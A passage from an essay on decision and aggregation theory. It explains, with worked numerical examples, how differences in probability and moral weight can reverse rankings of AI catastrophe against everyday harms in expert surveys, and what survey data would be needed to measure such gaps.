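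The apparent effect of a belief on the gap in concern can reverse when two groups draw opposite conclusions from that belief, as some participants in the adversarial collaboration did about very rapid economic growth. If two groups disagreed in this way, one group's higher growth forecast could seem to widen or narrow the gap, depending on whose reasoning the researcher used.

### Which difference changes the ranking?

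A ranking records only which score is larger, so small changes can reverse it and large ones can leave it alone. Suppose group A gives a catastrophe a 3% chance and a weight of 100, and group B gives it 0.38% and a weight of 20. The weights are invented. Both groups score the everyday harm at 1. Swapping one ingredient at a time gives these scores for the catastrophe:

| | Weight of 100 | Weight of 20 |
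|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3% | 3 (group A) | 0.6 |
| Probability of 0.38% | 0.38 | 0.076 (group B) |

Group A ranks catastrophe first. If A adopted either B's probability or B's weight, the score would fall below 1 and A's ranking would reverse. Group B ranks everyday harm first, and would still do so if it adopted only A's probability or only A's weight.

Catastrophe comes first only if a group has both the higher probability and the higher weight. A researcher who started from A could therefore say that probability explains the entire disagreement, and could say the same about weight. A researcher who started from B would find that neither explains it, even though the four numbers are the same.

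A could convince B that the chance of catastrophe is 3%, as A believes, and still not change B's ranking. With a weight of 20, B would rank catastrophe first only if B put the chance above 5%.

The result also depends on how bad the everyday harm is:

| Score of the everyday harm | A adopts B's probability | A adopts B's weight | B adopts A's probability | B adopts A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
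| 1 | Reverses | Reverses | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | Reverses | No change | Reverses | No change |
| 0.3 | No change | No change | Reverses | Reverses |

In the first row, for example, A's ranking would reverse if A adopted B's weight, because A would then score the catastrophe at 0.6, which is below 1.

When the everyday harm scores 0.5, A and B would each change their ranking if they adopted the other's probability, but not if they adopted the other's weight. At 0.3, B would change its ranking if it adopted either of A's numbers. The log shares stay at 56% for probability and 44% for weight in both cases. A Shapley average applied to the ranking would give each factor half the credit at scores of both 1 and 0.3, although B would need to adopt both of A's numbers to change its ranking in the first case and only one in the second. Reporting the results of all four swaps distinguishes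 these cases.

### How averages can reverse a unanimous ranking

Researchers often describe a group by its average probability and average weight. Suppose one rater gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a weight of 4, and another gives it a 1% chance and a weight of 80. Both score it at 0.8, and the everyday harm scores 1, so both rank the everyday harm first. But their average probability is 10.5% and their average weight is 42, which gives the catastrophe a score of 0.105 × 42, or about 4.4, and ranks it first, although neither rater does.

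The error arises because the rater with the high probability has the low weight. Multiplying the averages combines one rater's belief that the catastrophe is likely with the other's view that it would be terrible. This can also create an apparent disagreement between groups. If two people in a second group both give a probability of 2% and a weight of 40, all four raters score the catastrophe at 0.8, but multiplying the averages gives the first group a score 5.5 times the second's.

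Researchers can avoid this by calculating each person's score before averaging. Geometric means also work, since they are about 4.5% and 17.9, and their product is again 0.8. They are suitable for describing a gap but make a poor group forecast, because the geometric means of the two raters' probabilities that the catastrophe will and won't happen are 4.5% and 89%, which don't add up to 100%.

The units used to measure harm also matter. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a rule that gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst outcomes. If the catastrophe counts as 1 for both raters, the everyday harm counts as 1/4 for the first and 1/80 for the second, or 0.131 on average. The catastrophe's average expected harm is then 0.105, which is lower, so the everyday harm still ranks first.

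Rescaling does not help in every case. Suppose two raters both give the catastrophe a 10% chance and a weight of 1. One gives a smaller harm a 90% chance and a weight of 0.1, and the other gives it a 10% chance and a weight of 0.9. Both score the smaller harm at 0.09 and the catastrophe at 0.1, so both rank the catastrophe first. Averaging their chances and weights gives the smaller harm a 50% chance and a weight of 0.5, for a score of 0.25, which ranks it above the catastrophe.

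### Why no averaging rule solves the problem

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a better formula cannot remove the difficulty in general. They required a group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any probability that all members agree on, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs can meet these conditions, meaning that the group takes all its probabilities from one member.

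Averaging probabilities and weights separately doesn't let any one rater dictate the result, so it must sometimes overrule a preference that every rater shares. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group that also wants to update rationally on new evidence must average values arithmetically and combine beliefs geometrically. For the first two raters, in their original units, this gives a probability of about 4.8% and a weight of 42. The resulting score of 2 still reverses their ranking.

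Perhaps a group should sometimes overrule a preference that all its members share. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues against the principle that society should always respect a unanimous preference. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and would welcome that. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. They all want the bridge because their disagreement about its effects offsets their disagreement about values.

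Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge. Preferences matter to the observer because of the reasons behind them, and these reasons conflict. The two raters who put everyday harm first also agree for conflicting reasons. One thinks the catastrophe is fairly likely but not much worse than the everyday harm, while the other thinks it is unlikely but would be far worse. They would no longer put everyday harm first if they both accepted the first rater's probability and the second rater's weight, which together give a score of 16.

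Mongin says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to the opposite choice either, so it doesn't show that the averages are right. In a survey of AI experts, two people who give the same ranking may disagree more about beliefs and values than two who give different rankings.

Mongin also considers a narrower principle, under which unanimity counts only when people agree on the underlying probabilities and values. This avoids the impossibility, but he finds it unconvincing because people can agree on a probability and all be wrong in a way an observer could detect. For example, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn with 99 black balls and one white ball, then put it back. Each estimates the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew white says 1%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say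 1%, an observer can work out that both drew white and the number is certainly even, whereas averaging their answers would give 1%.

In this example, the two people would correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's estimates. AI experts may also hold separate pieces of evidence, which is a reason to let them exchange arguments before a researcher combines their forecasts. Some disagreement might remain after the exchange, because people can interpret the same evidence differently.

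Letting people give probability ranges does not remove the problem. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians accept the same range of 20% to 80% but can still support a reform for conflicting reasons. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broader class of preferences than the standard theory covers.

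These theorems are about how a group should decide. A researcher who only wants to explain a gap doesn't need to form a single group opinion, and can keep each person's probability, severity and weight together.

### The data a real estimate needs

To replace the invented totals with measured ones, researchers would need the following from each respondent:

- A stated priority ratio for a named catastrophe and a named everyday harm. Rankings are not enough, because they don't show how far apart the two risks are.
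- A probability for each risk, with the same definition, deadline and assumptions about policy for everyone.
- The full range of expected harm, divided into deaths, money and other losses, including any future lives the respondent thinks would be lost.
- Moral weights for those losses, in common units, from questions that don't depend on how likely the event is. Refusals to trade one harm for another need a separate category.
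- The respondent's field and type of work, so that researchers can compare AI safety specialists with AI ethicists instead of treating all experts as one group.
- Views on tractability and existing spending, in case these affected the stated priority ratio.

The stated ratio is essential because it shows what the model leaves out. If Erik states a ratio of 20 but his other answers imply 2, a decomposition should report the unexplained factor of ten as a fourth part. Adding this factor to moral weight would treat every omitted harm, careless answer and judgement about tractability as a difference in values.

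Some respondents should also answer the same questions again a few weeks later. If a person's stated weight for a death doubles between the two surveys without any change of mind, then a twofold difference between two people is weak evidence that their values differ. Random errors like this partly cancel out in a group average, but a misleading question could push everyone's answers in the same direction.

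The groups must also be large enough. If individual probabilities typically differ from their group's geometric mean by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 on the log10 scale), an estimated tenfold gap between two groups of eleven people, as in the adversarial collaboration, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5-fold to 70-fold. With 100 people in each group, the interval would be about 5-fold to 19-fold.
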